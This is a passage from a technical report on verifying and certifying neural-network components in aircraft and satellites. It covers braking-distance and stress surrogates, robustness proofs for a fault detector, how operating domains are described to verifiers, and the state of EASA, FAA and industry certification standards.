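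A formal proof would cover every landing in the domain, whereas this guarantee covers a share of them and does not identify the rest. Suppose one landing in 200,000 involves a particular combination of brake faults, and the surrogate always falls short in that case, when the pilot most needs it. A calibration set of 181,000 samples may well contain no such landing, and the guarantee would still be true despite these failures.

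The guarantee also depends on the distribution of the samples. Ducoffe points out that certification authorities want the assumed operating domain to be larger than the real one. This is cautious for a proof that covers every point in the domain, but not for a failure rate averaged over it. If half the samples represent landings that never happen, the failure rate on real landings could be twice the guaranteed one.

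In return, the method needs no assumptions about the network or the simulation and works for a network of any size.

Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, obtained a real proof by adding an assumption, namely that the reference never decreases when an input increases. Braking distance behaves this way with speed. The method divides the input space into boxes, each with a lowest corner y and a highest corner y′. It then trains a network that also never decreases, which non-negative weights and an increasing activation function ensure. If g(y) ≥ f(y′) in every box, then for any x in a box

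g(x) ≥ g(y) ≥ f(y′) ≥ f(x)

Suppose a box covers landing speeds from 60 to 62 metres per second and the reference gives 1,200 metres at 62. Then the network must predict at least 1,200 metres at 60, and it cannot predict less anywhere else in the box. Checking one corner of each box proves the property for the whole domain.

This guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. In Ducoffe's talk, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 3.3 for an ordinary network and 445.7 for one with the guarantee. The probabilistic method's best result corresponds to about 10, though the two experiments may not be strictly comparable. The number of boxes can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Gauffriau and colleagues reduced the number by using large boxes where the reference hardly changes, but they still restrict the method to a moderate number of inputs.

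Ducoffe also described a way to prove overestimation without forcing the network to be monotonic. The method uses linear bounds to limit the network's output over each small region, and a fine table or the monotonicity of the reference to limit the true distance there. In the braking example, the bounds showed that the network was highly conservative, which suggests that engineers could reduce its predictions without losing the guarantee.

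### When worse brakes shorten the predicted distance

Besides overestimating the distance, a braking surrogate needs to be monotonic in some of its inputs, a property called partial monotonicity. If one brake fails and nothing else changes, the predicted distance should not fall. Collins Aerospace set the same kind of requirement for its bearing-life estimator.

In *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (2022), a thesis carried out with Airbus, Vidot tested it on a braking-distance network with 15 inputs and two layers of 30 and 29 ReLU neurons. Ten of the inputs describe the state of the four brakes. Each brake can be normal, altered, in emergency mode, burst or released, in order of increasing severity. The network does not distinguish between the two brakes on the same side, so there are 15 possible states per side and 225 for the aircraft.

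The verifier encodes the network twice in one MILP problem, once with the better brakes and once with the worse ones, and keeps the other inputs equal. For each part of the input space, it checks whether any pair of cases breaks the rule and, if so, whether any pair obeys it. It counts a part as entirely faulty if no pair obeys the rule, and splits a part with both kinds of pair into smaller parts for the next round.

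| Round | Parts in the full division | Share of the space that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 0.03% to 11.57% |
| 2 | 259,200 | 0.45% to 4.11% |
| 3 | 6,480,000 | 1.12% to 1.95% |
| 4 | 25,920,000 | 1.29% to 1.72% |
| 5 | 103,680,000 | 1.39% to 1.61% |

All five rounds took less than ten hours on a laptop. The result covers the network's whole input space, unlike the local properties of the bearing-life estimator. This was feasible partly because the braking network has only 59 hidden neurons.

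The percentages give equal weight to every part of the space, but most aircraft land with four working brakes, so the percentages are not the share of landings affected. They also do not measure whether the predicted distance falls by one metre or by hundreds, which Vidot proposed to measure next. The list of faulty parts of the space is probably more useful than the total, because a controller could switch to another method in those parts, as the ACAS Xu hybrid switches to its table.

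The method first appeared in *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* (2022). In *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (2024), Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues expect that future regulations may require formal checks of partial monotonicity. Airbus hosted *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a tutorial on analysing such surrogates with abstract interpretation.

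### Predicting stress from loads

Maintenance schedules usually assume that every aircraft in a fleet has had similarly heavy use. Replacing parts according to each aircraft's own history would be cheaper, but it would require calculating the stresses from all its past flights, and simulations are too slow for that. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) examines neural networks that do this calculation instead.

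Each network takes 216 loads and predicts 81 stresses in different parts of the structure. It has two hidden layers of 165 ReLU neurons each and about 76,600 weights and biases, nearly six times as many as an ACAS Xu network, though the number of hidden neurons is similar. Ducoffe and colleagues trained five versions, for between 2 and 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They describe all five as research prototypes, less mature than the models Airbus is developing for use.

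The property is local stability. Every load may change by up to 5% of its own value, independently of the others. For each of the 81 outputs, the permitted change depends on the original prediction fᵢ(x):

if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10, the output may change by at most 1

if |fᵢ(x)| > 10, the output may change by at most 5% of |fᵢ(x)|

A predicted stress of 40 must therefore stay between 38 and 42, and a prediction of 8 must stay between 7 and 9. The fixed limit keeps the rule from being too strict near zero, where 5% of a stress of 0.1 would be only 0.005. The permitted range looks like a bow tie when plotted against the prediction, so the study calls the small-stress zone the "knot" and the rest the "wings".

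The limit on how much the output may change drops abruptly where the two zones meet. It is 1 at a stress of 10 but only about 0.5 just above 10, and it does not return to 1 until the stress reaches 20.

### Attack first, then prove

Before this study, Airbus assessed stability by sampling random points near each test case. Because 216 loads change at once, sampling covers very little of the region around each case. Ducoffe and colleagues replaced it with a three-stage process in which each later stage handles only the cases the previous one left unresolved.

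The program first runs an attack. For each output, it calculates how to change the loads to push the prediction up or down fastest, then takes 20 small steps in that direction, keeping each load within its 5% range. With two directions for each of 81 outputs, it makes 162 attempts per test point, and one success refutes stability there.

The next step computes CROWN bounds, which give a guaranteed range for each of the 81 outputs. If all of these ranges lie inside the permitted range, the point is stable. A MILP solver then decides any remaining points, with a single query that covers all 162 limits.

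| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by the attack | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by CROWN bounds | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by MILP | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for the attack and MILP | 19.8 s | 580 s |
| Time for the bounds and MILP | 267 s | 827 s |
| Time for MILP alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

All 1,000 test points received a definite answer. For the network trained for 2 epochs, the three stages took a sixteenth of the time that MILP alone needed. For the other network, they took less than a third. Most of the time saved on the 2-epoch network came from the attack. Without the attack, the solver had to find all 442 counterexamples without help from the bounds.

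The attack found every unstable point in about 11 seconds, and MILP found no others. The attack would have been enough for an engineer who only wanted to know how stable a network of this size is, but nobody could have known that without the proofs. Ducoffe and colleagues expect that more stable networks may need stronger attacks.

Airbus has published the software, which includes *Decomon* and AIROBAS. Decomon calculates upper and lower limits on the outputs of networks written with TensorFlow and Keras. AIROBAS runs the whole verification sequence and lets users add or replace stages. Its worked examples include a surrogate model that estimates braking distance.

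### Why nearly half the points failed

Longer training did not make the networks more stable. The attack succeeded on 44.2% of points after 2 epochs and on 44.8% after 500. Between 50 and 2,000 epochs, the effect depended heavily on the output. Longer training also slowed verification, because the bounds settled fewer points and the solver took an average of 13 seconds for each remaining point, compared with 1 second for the 2-epoch network. Ducoffe and colleagues concluded that engineers have to include stability in the training objective.

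Another reason may be that the simulation itself fails the rule. In many structures, stress is roughly a weighted sum of the loads, and some loads partly cancel others. Suppose one load contributes 100 to a stress and another contributes −80, giving 20. If the first load grows by 5% and the second shrinks by 5%, the contributions become 105 and −76, and the stress becomes 29. The rule allows a change of only 1, so a surrogate that copied this relationship perfectly would count as unstable.

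For a pure weighted sum, the 5% limit can hold only if every load pushes the stress in the same direction. This would fit the finding that nearly all the counterexamples concerned stresses above 10. Because the original simulation serves as a reference, engineers could test this explanation by running the counterexamples through it. Ducoffe and colleagues do not report such a test, but they suggest examining whether looser limits are feasible.

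In her 2024 talk, Ducoffe reported that about 40% of the outputs were problematic and that most of the others were naturally robust. Her team tried adding disturbed loads to the training data. In one version, they labelled each disturbed load with the correct stress for the undisturbed load, which teaches the network to ignore changes that may be real. Her plots of the results include networks that are stable but inaccurate.

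The team also tried certified training, which penalises guaranteed bounds that fall outside the permitted range. This reduced the attack's success rate by 5% to 10% compared with earlier models when used on separate networks for five problematic outputs.

Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that the method verifies stability around a finite number of points and cannot prove it for the whole domain. The 1,000 test points follow the same distribution as the training data. If they are also representative of real flights, the 2-epoch network is stable at about 56% of flight conditions, give or take 3 percentage points. For a condition outside the test set, an engineer would have to run the check again, which usually takes a fraction of a second.

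### A fault detector for satellites

The stress network calculates stresses directly from the loads, so the verifier covers the whole calculation. Thales and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm had a harder problem, because conventional software processes the data before a network receives them.

A satellite turns by changing the speed of its reaction wheels, which are discs driven by electric motors. The wheels' bearings wear, and nobody can repair them in orbit. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues studied a detector intended to run on the satellite and warn the ground station before a wheel fails. The detector looks for four types of anomaly, A to D, each with three levels of urgency.

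The detector uses two signals: the wheel's spin rate ω and the friction torque f, which it estimates from the motor's total torque. A simple physical model connects them:

f = d · sign(ω) + v · ω + noise

Here d is the dry friction between solid surfaces in the bearing, and v measures the drag of the lubricant. The software finds when d jumps, fits the model to each interval between jumps, and calculates the average of d and v. It also builds two histograms of jump size. One contains increases followed by a matching decrease, which are typical of anomaly C, and the other contains the remaining jumps, which are typical of anomaly D.

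Fixed thresholds on the averages identify anomalies A and B. Two networks, each with one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons, classify the histograms as no anomaly or as one of the three urgency levels. On validation data, the complete detector caught 99.6% of anomalies, and 97.1% of its alarms were genuine.

### Ten samples in place of a set

Longuet and colleagues wanted to prove that a disturbed signal keeps its original classification. To do this properly, they needed the set of all histograms that disturbed signals could produce. They knew of no tool that could calculate this set through the processing stage, which consists of complex mathematics written in Python.

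They approximated it instead by disturbing each signal ten times, calculating the ten histograms and recording the smallest and largest value in each bin. Marabou then checked every histogram within these limits, with one query for each of the three wrong classes. For networks this small, Marabou always reaches an answer.

The proof is exact for the network, but the limits only approximate the histograms that a disturbed signal could produce. They may leave out some of these histograms, so a proof does not guarantee that the classification will hold. They may also include impossible histograms, because they treat the bins separately even though the bins depend on one another, so a counterexample may be one that no signal could produce.

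Longuet and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. They found that the limits changed little after ten samples and judged the approximation rather good. Some caution is warranted because, for a continuous random quantity, an eleventh sample has a 2 in 11 (18%) probability of falling outside the range of the first ten. The probability is lower for a bin that often takes the same value, but a histogram has many bins and falls outside the limits if any one of them does.

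The team tried six disturbances on correctly classified signals:

| Disturbance | Effect on the classification |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | The least harmful of the random noises |
| Gaussian noise | More harmful than uniform noise |
| Poisson noise | The most harmful |
| Slow drift, as from a degrading sensor | Little change |
| Missing data, from 0.1% to 50% | Little change for most classes |
| Scaling of the whole signal | Strong effect above 2% |

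The noise levels were low, with the strongest averaging just under 2% of the signal's amplitude. With more noise than that, the networks were never robust.

In many of the failures, only the urgency level changed. When Longuet and colleagues counted only whether the detector still recognised an anomaly, the results improved for every disturbance, and scaling became much less of a problem. The improvement for scaling makes sense if urgency depends on the size of the friction jumps, because scaling the signal changes their size but not their number. At the highest levels of Poisson noise, however, the risk of missing an anomaly still reached 100%.

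The study gives no solving times, but they should be short, because ten neurons have at most 1,024 on/off combinations. The team stopped at ten samples because the running time was rising sharply, so producing the disturbed histograms may well have taken longer than solving.

### Regions where the answer is certain

Longuet and colleagues concluded that formal methods are mature enough for industrial use, even for algorithms that were not designed to be verified. That conclusion is fair for the two networks, although they are among the smallest in any of the manufacturers' studies. For the detector as a whole, the study shows that a team can obtain useful evidence without an end-to-end proof.

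Its firmest results do not depend on the ten samples. The team looked for conditions on the histogram itself that force the network for anomaly C to give a particular answer. Each condition is linear, so Marabou can handle it. A typical one limits the weighted sum

1 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 3 · h₃ + …

where hᵢ is the value in bin i, so that larger jumps count for more. If every bin lies within the range seen for urgency level 1 and the weighted sum is between 1.32 and 1.83, the network always answers C1. A similar pair of conditions, with a sum between 2.56 and 4.29, guarantees C3. The answer "no C" also needs limits on the average of neighbouring bins.

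These regions include all of the real C3 histograms, 98.7% of those without anomaly C and 89% of the C1 histograms. Software on the satellite could check directly whether a new histogram met the conditions, and if it did, it would not matter how noise had affected the signal. The team found no such conditions for C2 or for any level of anomaly D. The detector also grades anomaly D least accurately, reporting 19% of level 2 cases as level 3 and 14% of level 3 cases as level 2.

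## How the operating domain is described to a verifier

Some of the counterexamples for Thales's fault detector may be histograms that no signal could produce, and most verification studies have some version of this problem. A counterexample matters only if the aircraft could meet that input. For a proof to matter, the region being verified must contain the inputs that the aircraft will meet.

EASA calls the conditions in which a learned component must work as intended its operational design domain (ODD). Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that an ODD has to give the range and distribution of each operating parameter. It also has to be more detailed than the operational domain, which describes the surroundings of the whole system. (Carmakers use "ODD" for the system-level description.) A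 verifier can use the ranges but not the distributions, because it needs a region with definite limits and treats common and rare inputs alike.

### Balls, boxes and linked inputs

Suppose two sensors measure the same temperature. Both readings run from 0 to 1, and they never differ by more than 0.1 while the sensors work. If one reading is plotted against the other, the possible pairs form a band around the diagonal of a unit square. The band leaves out two triangles with legs of 0.9 and a combined area of 0.9² = 0.81, so the band fills 19% of the square.

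Local robustness proofs cover such a band with small balls around test points. Each ball is a square because the two readings can change independently. At a radius of 0.05, its area is 0.01, so covering the band takes at least 19 proofs. Three independent pairs of sensors would need at least 19³ = 6,859 proofs, and ten pairs about 6 trillion. Even small balls can contain impossible inputs. For example, the ball around (0.5, 0.6) includes (0.45, 0.65), where the readings differ by 0.2.

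A box gives each input its own range and covers the whole band in a single query. All ten ACAS Xu properties use boxes, according to *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019). If an engineer takes the ranges from the two sensors' training data, the box is the whole square, and 81% of it consists of impossible inputs. With three independent pairs of sensors, only 0.19³, or 0.7%, of the box consists of possible inputs.

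A proof over the box is still valid, because the box contains the band, but a failed proof is hard to interpret. Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the property is that y is at most 0.15. Inside the band y never exceeds 0.1, so the property holds for every input that can occur. Over the box, a verifier will report a counterexample such as (1, 0), where y = 1. The engineer can dismiss this point because it lies outside the band, but there are infinitely many others like it, and dismissing them one at a time doesn't rule out a real counterexample inside the band.

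Boeing's avoidance network is a more extreme case because two of its eight inputs determine a third, so the possible inputs have zero volume in the eight-dimensional input space. Cofer's slides on the Marabou study of this network list "Coverage of input space?" as an open question.

### The convex hull as an input region

In the talk abstract *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Cong Liu describes boxes built from training ranges as common practice but overly conservative, because sensor readings of the same surroundings are often strongly correlated. Liu proposes a tighter region, the convex hull of the data, which is the smallest region that contains every data point and the whole straight line between any two of the region's points. With enough readings from the two temperature sensors, the hull would be almost exactly the band. The abstract is probably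 for the High Confidence Software and Systems (HCSS) conference in Annapolis in May 2026, since the same website hosts the conference's pages and HCSS's *Call for Presentations* lists "Assuring AI" as a theme.

An engineer can describe a hull to a verifier by its faces or by its corners. Each flat face is one linear inequality, so the band becomes

x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.1, x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.1, 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1

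SMT and MILP verifiers already look for solutions to long lists of linear inequalities, and a few more are easy to add. The other description writes each input as a weighted average of the data points v₁ to vₙ:

x = λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1

This works like the extra layer Airbus used for brightness. The data points are the new layer's fixed weights, and the verifier searches over the λs instead of x. Any data point that is an average of others can be left out, so the six corners are enough for the band.

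Describing the domain by its corners also suits tools such as CROWN, which compute a linear upper bound on the output, because a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner. For example, x₁ − x₂ is −0.1, 0 or 0.1 at the band's six corners, so it cannot exceed 0.1 anywhere in the band. Interval arithmetic would give a maximum of 1, because it uses only the range of each reading and ignores how the two are related.

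Liu writes that leading verifiers support hulls "natively". This is plausible for the solver-based ones, though the choice of shape affects how much computation is needed. *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification* (Bak, Dohmen and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between simple shapes such as intervals, which are less precise, and more expressive ones such as star sets, which scale less well. Some newer tools do work with slanted regions. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) splits the input space along arbitrary planes, so the resulting pieces are generally not boxes.

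Liu reports that case studies on industrial-scale aerospace networks demonstrate the hull's effectiveness, but the abstract does not identify the networks, properties or tools, and gives no figures. The abstract is therefore weak evidence that hulls solve the problem, though it is good evidence that engineers at Collins find boxes unsatisfactory.

### What a hull lets in and leaves out

A hull has flat faces, so it fits a curved relationship between two inputs badly. Dynamic pressure, which aircraft use to measure airspeed, grows with the square of the speed at constant air density. If speed and pressure are both scaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible pairs lie on the curve y = x². Their hull is the region between this curve and the line y = x. It fills a sixth of the box, but only the points on the curve are possible.

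Several small hulls fit better than one large one. If the engineer divides the speed range into k equal parts and takes a hull for each, the total area falls to 1/(6k²), so ten hulls, with one query each, cover less than 0.2% of the square. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) uses linear pieces for a related purpose, replacing the equations that define safe regions with linear ones that Reluplex can accept.

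Leaving out real inputs is worse than including impossible ones, because it makes a proof seem to cover more than it does. A new value of a single reading has a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside the range of 1,000 earlier values. The bearing-life estimator takes at least 400 readings. If they were independent, 55% of new inputs would have at least one reading out of range and so fall outside the box. The hull is smaller than the box, so it would exclude even more. Real readings are correlated, which lowers the figure for the box, but a hull built from one summer's flights may still exclude an ordinary winter flight.

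Faulty records have the opposite effect and enlarge the hull. A single record of (1, 0), from a moment when one temperature sensor had failed, would enlarge it from 19% to almost 60% of the square. Deleting that record makes sense only if the aircraft can recognise the failure in flight. Otherwise the network will one day receive such an input, and the proof will not cover it. With two sensors, the aircraft can check whether the readings differ by more than 0.1 and use a fallback if they do.

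The number of faces can also grow very quickly. With 20 inputs, the hull of the 40 axis endpoints, two per input, has 2²⁰ faces, or about a million. Weighted averages avoid the faces and need only 40 weights here, but for a large data set with many inputs the verifier may need one weight for almost every record. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) lists poor scaling among the drawbacks of using a hull to measure how well data cover an ODD. Another drawback is that a new sample inside the hull does not raise the measured coverage, even if it fills a large gap. This second drawback does not affect proofs, because a verifier checks the gaps too.

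Other descriptions can follow the shape of the data more closely. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) uses kernels, functions that measure how close a new input is to known data points. The researchers checked the resulting region with a million samples from a vertical collision-avoidance system whose true domain they knew. For a system with an unknown domain, they would need separate data labelled as inside or outside the domain to decide how close an input must be to count as inside. *VeriFlow* instead trains a model of the data's distribution, built so that linear constraints can describe its most likely regions. A solver-based verifier can then search only those regions, but the proof depends on how well the model has learned the distribution.

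### Counting the combinations that the data miss

Researchers at DLR start from the intended domain and look for the parts that the data do not reach, whereas a hull is drawn around the data as they are. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) first merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain. They then work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another, which lets them exclude combinations that are impossible or harmless. Next they divide each parameter into bins, with finer bins where safety is more sensitive to the value. Finally they count how many combinations of bins contain at least one test scenario. They aim for 100% coverage, and a script lists every combination that is still missing.

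EASA and Collins had proposed a similar check in their ForMuLA report. According to Stefani and colleagues, they demonstrated it only for mission patterns against operating environments and relied on inspecting the result visually.

The DLR team tried the method on VerticalCAS, the system that Christensen and colleagues call VCAS. Its domain has five parameters: the relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the time τ to their closest approach and the previous advisory. One of the exclusions follows from simple kinematics. If the intruder flies level and the ownship can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, the largest altitude difference that can still lead to a near collision is

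h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

in feet, with τ in seconds. With ten seconds left, an intruder more than 633 feet above or below is out of reach. The other exclusion removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically.

| Stage | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All five parameters, divided into bins | 55,296,000 |
| Intruder's vertical speed and previous advisory each reduced to one bin | 192,000 |
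| After both exclusions | 76,416 |
| Of these, present in the data | 2,001 |

The data held 1.97 million recorded states but covered only 2.62% of the combinations that mattered, down from 3.36% before the exclusions. Stefani and colleagues expected a low result because nobody had designed the scenarios for coverage.

They also claim that the reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination, but this is doubtful. The kinematic limit is sound under its assumptions, whatever the network advises. But by a rough calculation it removes only about a fifth of the 192,000 combinations, and the rule about separating aircraft removes half of the rest. That rule assumes the aircraft will continue to separate. If the ownship is 150 feet below the intruder and descending, and the network wrongly advises a climb, the advice could cause a collision, and a test set without such encounters would not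 reveal the error.

The team had made the largest reduction earlier by dropping two parameters, which divided the number of combinations by 288. One was the previous advisory, which they left out because it does not describe the geometry of the encounter. But the version of the system that Christensen and colleagues compressed has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, so a data set could reach 100% coverage without ever running eight of them.

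Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a covered combination of bins is not necessarily safe, because a single scenario is enough for it to count as covered. Verification could check every point in a combination, since each one is a small box. The ACAS Xu group processed 304,000 boxes with bound propagation in about 15 minutes, so 76,416 should be manageable for a network of similar size. Collins describes a similar approach in a MathWorks video. Its engineers divide a bounded, low-dimensional input space into regions and use abstract interpretation to prove that the network's error stays below a limit throughout each region.

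Binning doesn't work with many inputs because the number of bin combinations grows too fast. Even with only two bins for each of 400 readings, the bearing-life estimator would have 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations. Merging parameters is meant to prevent this, but VerticalCAS was too small to need it, and Stefani and colleagues call their study a proof of concept.

### Weather outside, pixels inside

Neither approach works well for camera images, because engineers define the domain in terms such as rain, time of day and runway, while the network receives pixels. In a large collection of photographs, nearly every pixel is dark in some and bright in others, so a box built from the ranges admits almost any image, including random static. The hull is little better, because it contains the average of any two photographs. If the centreline is on the left in one and on the right in the other, their average is an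 impossible image with two faint centrelines. The hull will also almost certainly exclude a new photograph of a real runway, because each photograph has tens of thousands of pixel values.

A bin such as "light rain at dusk" doesn't give the verifier a region to check, because countless different photographs belong in it and no formula turns "light rain" into limits on pixel values. An engineer can still easily define the bin and check that the test set contains a photograph that belongs in it. The DLR method also excludes categories with no natural order, which would presumably include the choice of runway.

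Engineers can avoid the mismatch with a model that turns physical conditions into pixels, as the Stanford researchers did with their generated runway images. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) uses a more precise model for an airborne wildfire detector from the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems. A new fire seen from far away is smaller than one pixel of the infrared image, but the sensor's blur spreads the fire's signal over a 5 × 5 pixel patch. Four numbers determine the patch: two for the fire's position within the pixel, one for the blur and one for the intensity. The sensor's manufacturer supplied a function that calculates the patch from the position and blur, and had validated it in the laboratory.

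This function was too complicated for the verifiers, so the team trained a small network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The input region is then an ordinary box again, and each side has a physical meaning. The property requires the detector to report the fire for every combination of values in the box. These queries were much harder than the team's other queries, which varied only the intensity of a fixed fire pattern and all finished within five minutes.

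The proofs also depend on how closely the small network approximates the manufacturer's function, and each proof covers a single recorded background. Elbit's problem is unusually easy to model because the fire affects only 25 pixels and the sensor's blur is well understood. Rain, shadows and worn paint can change an entire runway image, and a model of their effect on the pixels would be far harder to validate.

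## What a certification authority can accept as proof

A proof over a well-described operating domain helps get an aircraft approved only if the authority accepts it as evidence. Aviation authorities already accept proofs about ordinary software, but the committees that wrote the rules were thinking of hand-written programs.

### How authorities approve airborne software

The law requires aircraft to be safe but does not specify how a programmer should demonstrate that they are. The methods come from standards bodies, mainly RTCA and SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. Their documents have no legal force, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European agency EASA recognise many of them as acceptable means of compliance. A manufacturer that follows one therefore does not have to justify its whole method from scratch.

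The standard for software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Each piece of software has a level that depends on the worst effect of a failure: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives and Level D software 26. Engineers break the system's requirements into more detailed ones, write code for each, and test the code against them.

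They also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose a program gives a warning if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is low. At Level C, one test that triggers the warning is enough, because it runs every statement. Level B also requires a test in which the warning stays off. Level A requires three tests to show that each condition can change the result by itself: one with both conditions true, one with only the gear up, and one with only the aircraft low.

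DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it could be false, and the engineers must justify every assumption. They must still run some tests on the real hardware. Airbus has used proofs in place of unit tests for some of the software on the A380.

A companion document, DO-330, covers the tools. A tool needs qualification if it automates or replaces a required check and nobody verifies its output. The effort required depends on the harm a faulty tool could do. A compiler-like tool that could insert an error into Level A software must meet the strictest of five qualification levels. A verification tool can only miss an error, so it falls into one of the two lowest levels.

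### Why a trained network does not fit

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi (Leonardo Helicopters), Fabre (Airbus Helicopters) and Cofer (Collins Aerospace), repeats Cofer's earlier point that neither tracing nor coverage works for a neural network. Coverage fails because a network does the same multiplications for every input, so one test can exercise all of them. The paper adds that the intended behaviour comes from training data instead of written requirements. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* likewise concludes that existing practices do not address learning from data.

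Verified properties restore part of the missing traceability. If an engineer proves that an estimator never predicts a longer life for a more worn bearing, the proof links that requirement directly to the network's behaviour, without tracing it through individual weights. This works only for requirements that engineers can write as a set of inputs and a set of allowed outputs. The ACAS Xu tables meet that condition almost completely, but the requirement "detect any vehicle on the taxiway" does not.

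### Learning assurance

EASA's approach, learning assurance, adds steps for data and training to the usual development process. Engineers draw the usual process as a V, with requirements on the way down and the corresponding checks on the way up. EASA's version is a W, and the extra V covers collecting the data, training the model and verifying it, before the engineers implement it on aircraft hardware and verify it again.

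Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several of the objectives, which require applicants to test the model on independent data that reflect real operation, quantify how well it will generalise to new inputs, and show that converting the trained model into the version on the aircraft does not make it worse. EASA's joint study with Collins, ForMuLA, linked formal methods to the objectives on stability, robustness and intended behaviour. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA is still exploring these methods as acceptable means of compliance.

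Robustness in EASA's sense is much broader than local robustness. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), the summary of EASA's research project on approving machine learning, lists edge cases, outliers, inputs unlike the training data and deliberate attacks under robustness. For images, it distinguishes disturbances to pixels from disturbances to objects and whole scenes. Most of the manufacturers' proofs concern disturbances to pixels, but Boeing's taxiing network failed because of a shadow and a crossing runway, which are changes to the scene.

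The size of the region a proof covers also matters. In a September overview for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". A proof over every box of the ACAS Xu input space addresses this directly for one network. The local proofs for the bearing-life estimator would also need an argument that the test data represent the domain.

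In EASA's MLEAP project, Galibert and colleagues found no single tool or method that could establish on its own that a data set was complete and representative, and every method they tested needed careful interpretation by experts. They also warn that some theoretical generalisation bounds based on the size of a network's weights are negatively correlated with how well networks generalise, so an applicant who chose the network with the better bound could end up with the worse network. For robustness, EASA's slides from the project, *MLEAP Project* (2023), list empirical, statistical and formal methods as alternatives. The consortium's findings are advice that EASA does not have to follow.

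### What is binding in October 2026

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but it applies to aircraft through aviation law, and the detailed rules there are still drafts. In November 2025, EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the act's requirements for high-risk systems. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA had planned to issue it in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

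Until then, applicants work with the concept paper. Its second issue, from March 2024, states that it is not definitive guidance, but EASA can apply it to a project through a Certification Review Item. This document records how the applicant and the agency will settle an unusual question. A proposed third issue adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate without a person present. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August.

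The industry standard, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983, is late. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE has worked on it since 2019. When the draft went out for comment in August 2025, slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due six months after that.

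| Document | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | In force; detailed rules for aviation still to come |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications | Draft; EASA's responses to comments pending |
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Guidance | Current; EASA can apply it to individual projects |
| EASA concept paper, issue 3 | Guidance | Draft; consultation over |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Industry standard | Draft |
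| FAA roadmap | Strategy | Current; no detailed certification rules |
| FAA Issue Paper | Agreement with one applicant | In use |

The first version of ED-324 will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. It is also limited to models trained by supervised learning and then frozen, according to The Air Current. That would leave out Boeing's avoidance network, which learned by trial and error. EASA has set similar limits for its first approvals.

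These limits matter for formal verification because proofs are most valuable where failures are most serious. An FAA report treats a runway-alignment system as Level A, and a network that steers an aircraft or guides its landing could easily be classed the same way. The applications that most need a proof therefore have no agreed certification route yet. At Level D, a proof has little to replace, because conventional software does not have to meet a coverage target.

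System design may help avoid this problem. Under the usual rules for aircraft systems, a function whose failure would be catastrophic can combine a Level A channel with an independent Level C channel. A network could be the Level C channel, with a conventional backup to take over from it. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction in level merely because a network is part of a larger system, so the applicant would have to show that the backup is independent.

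### The cruise-level network

The FAA starts from individual applications. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* favours using existing processes wherever they work and starting gradually with low-risk functions. An applicant with an unusual design negotiates an Issue Paper, which records the agreed means of compliance for that design.

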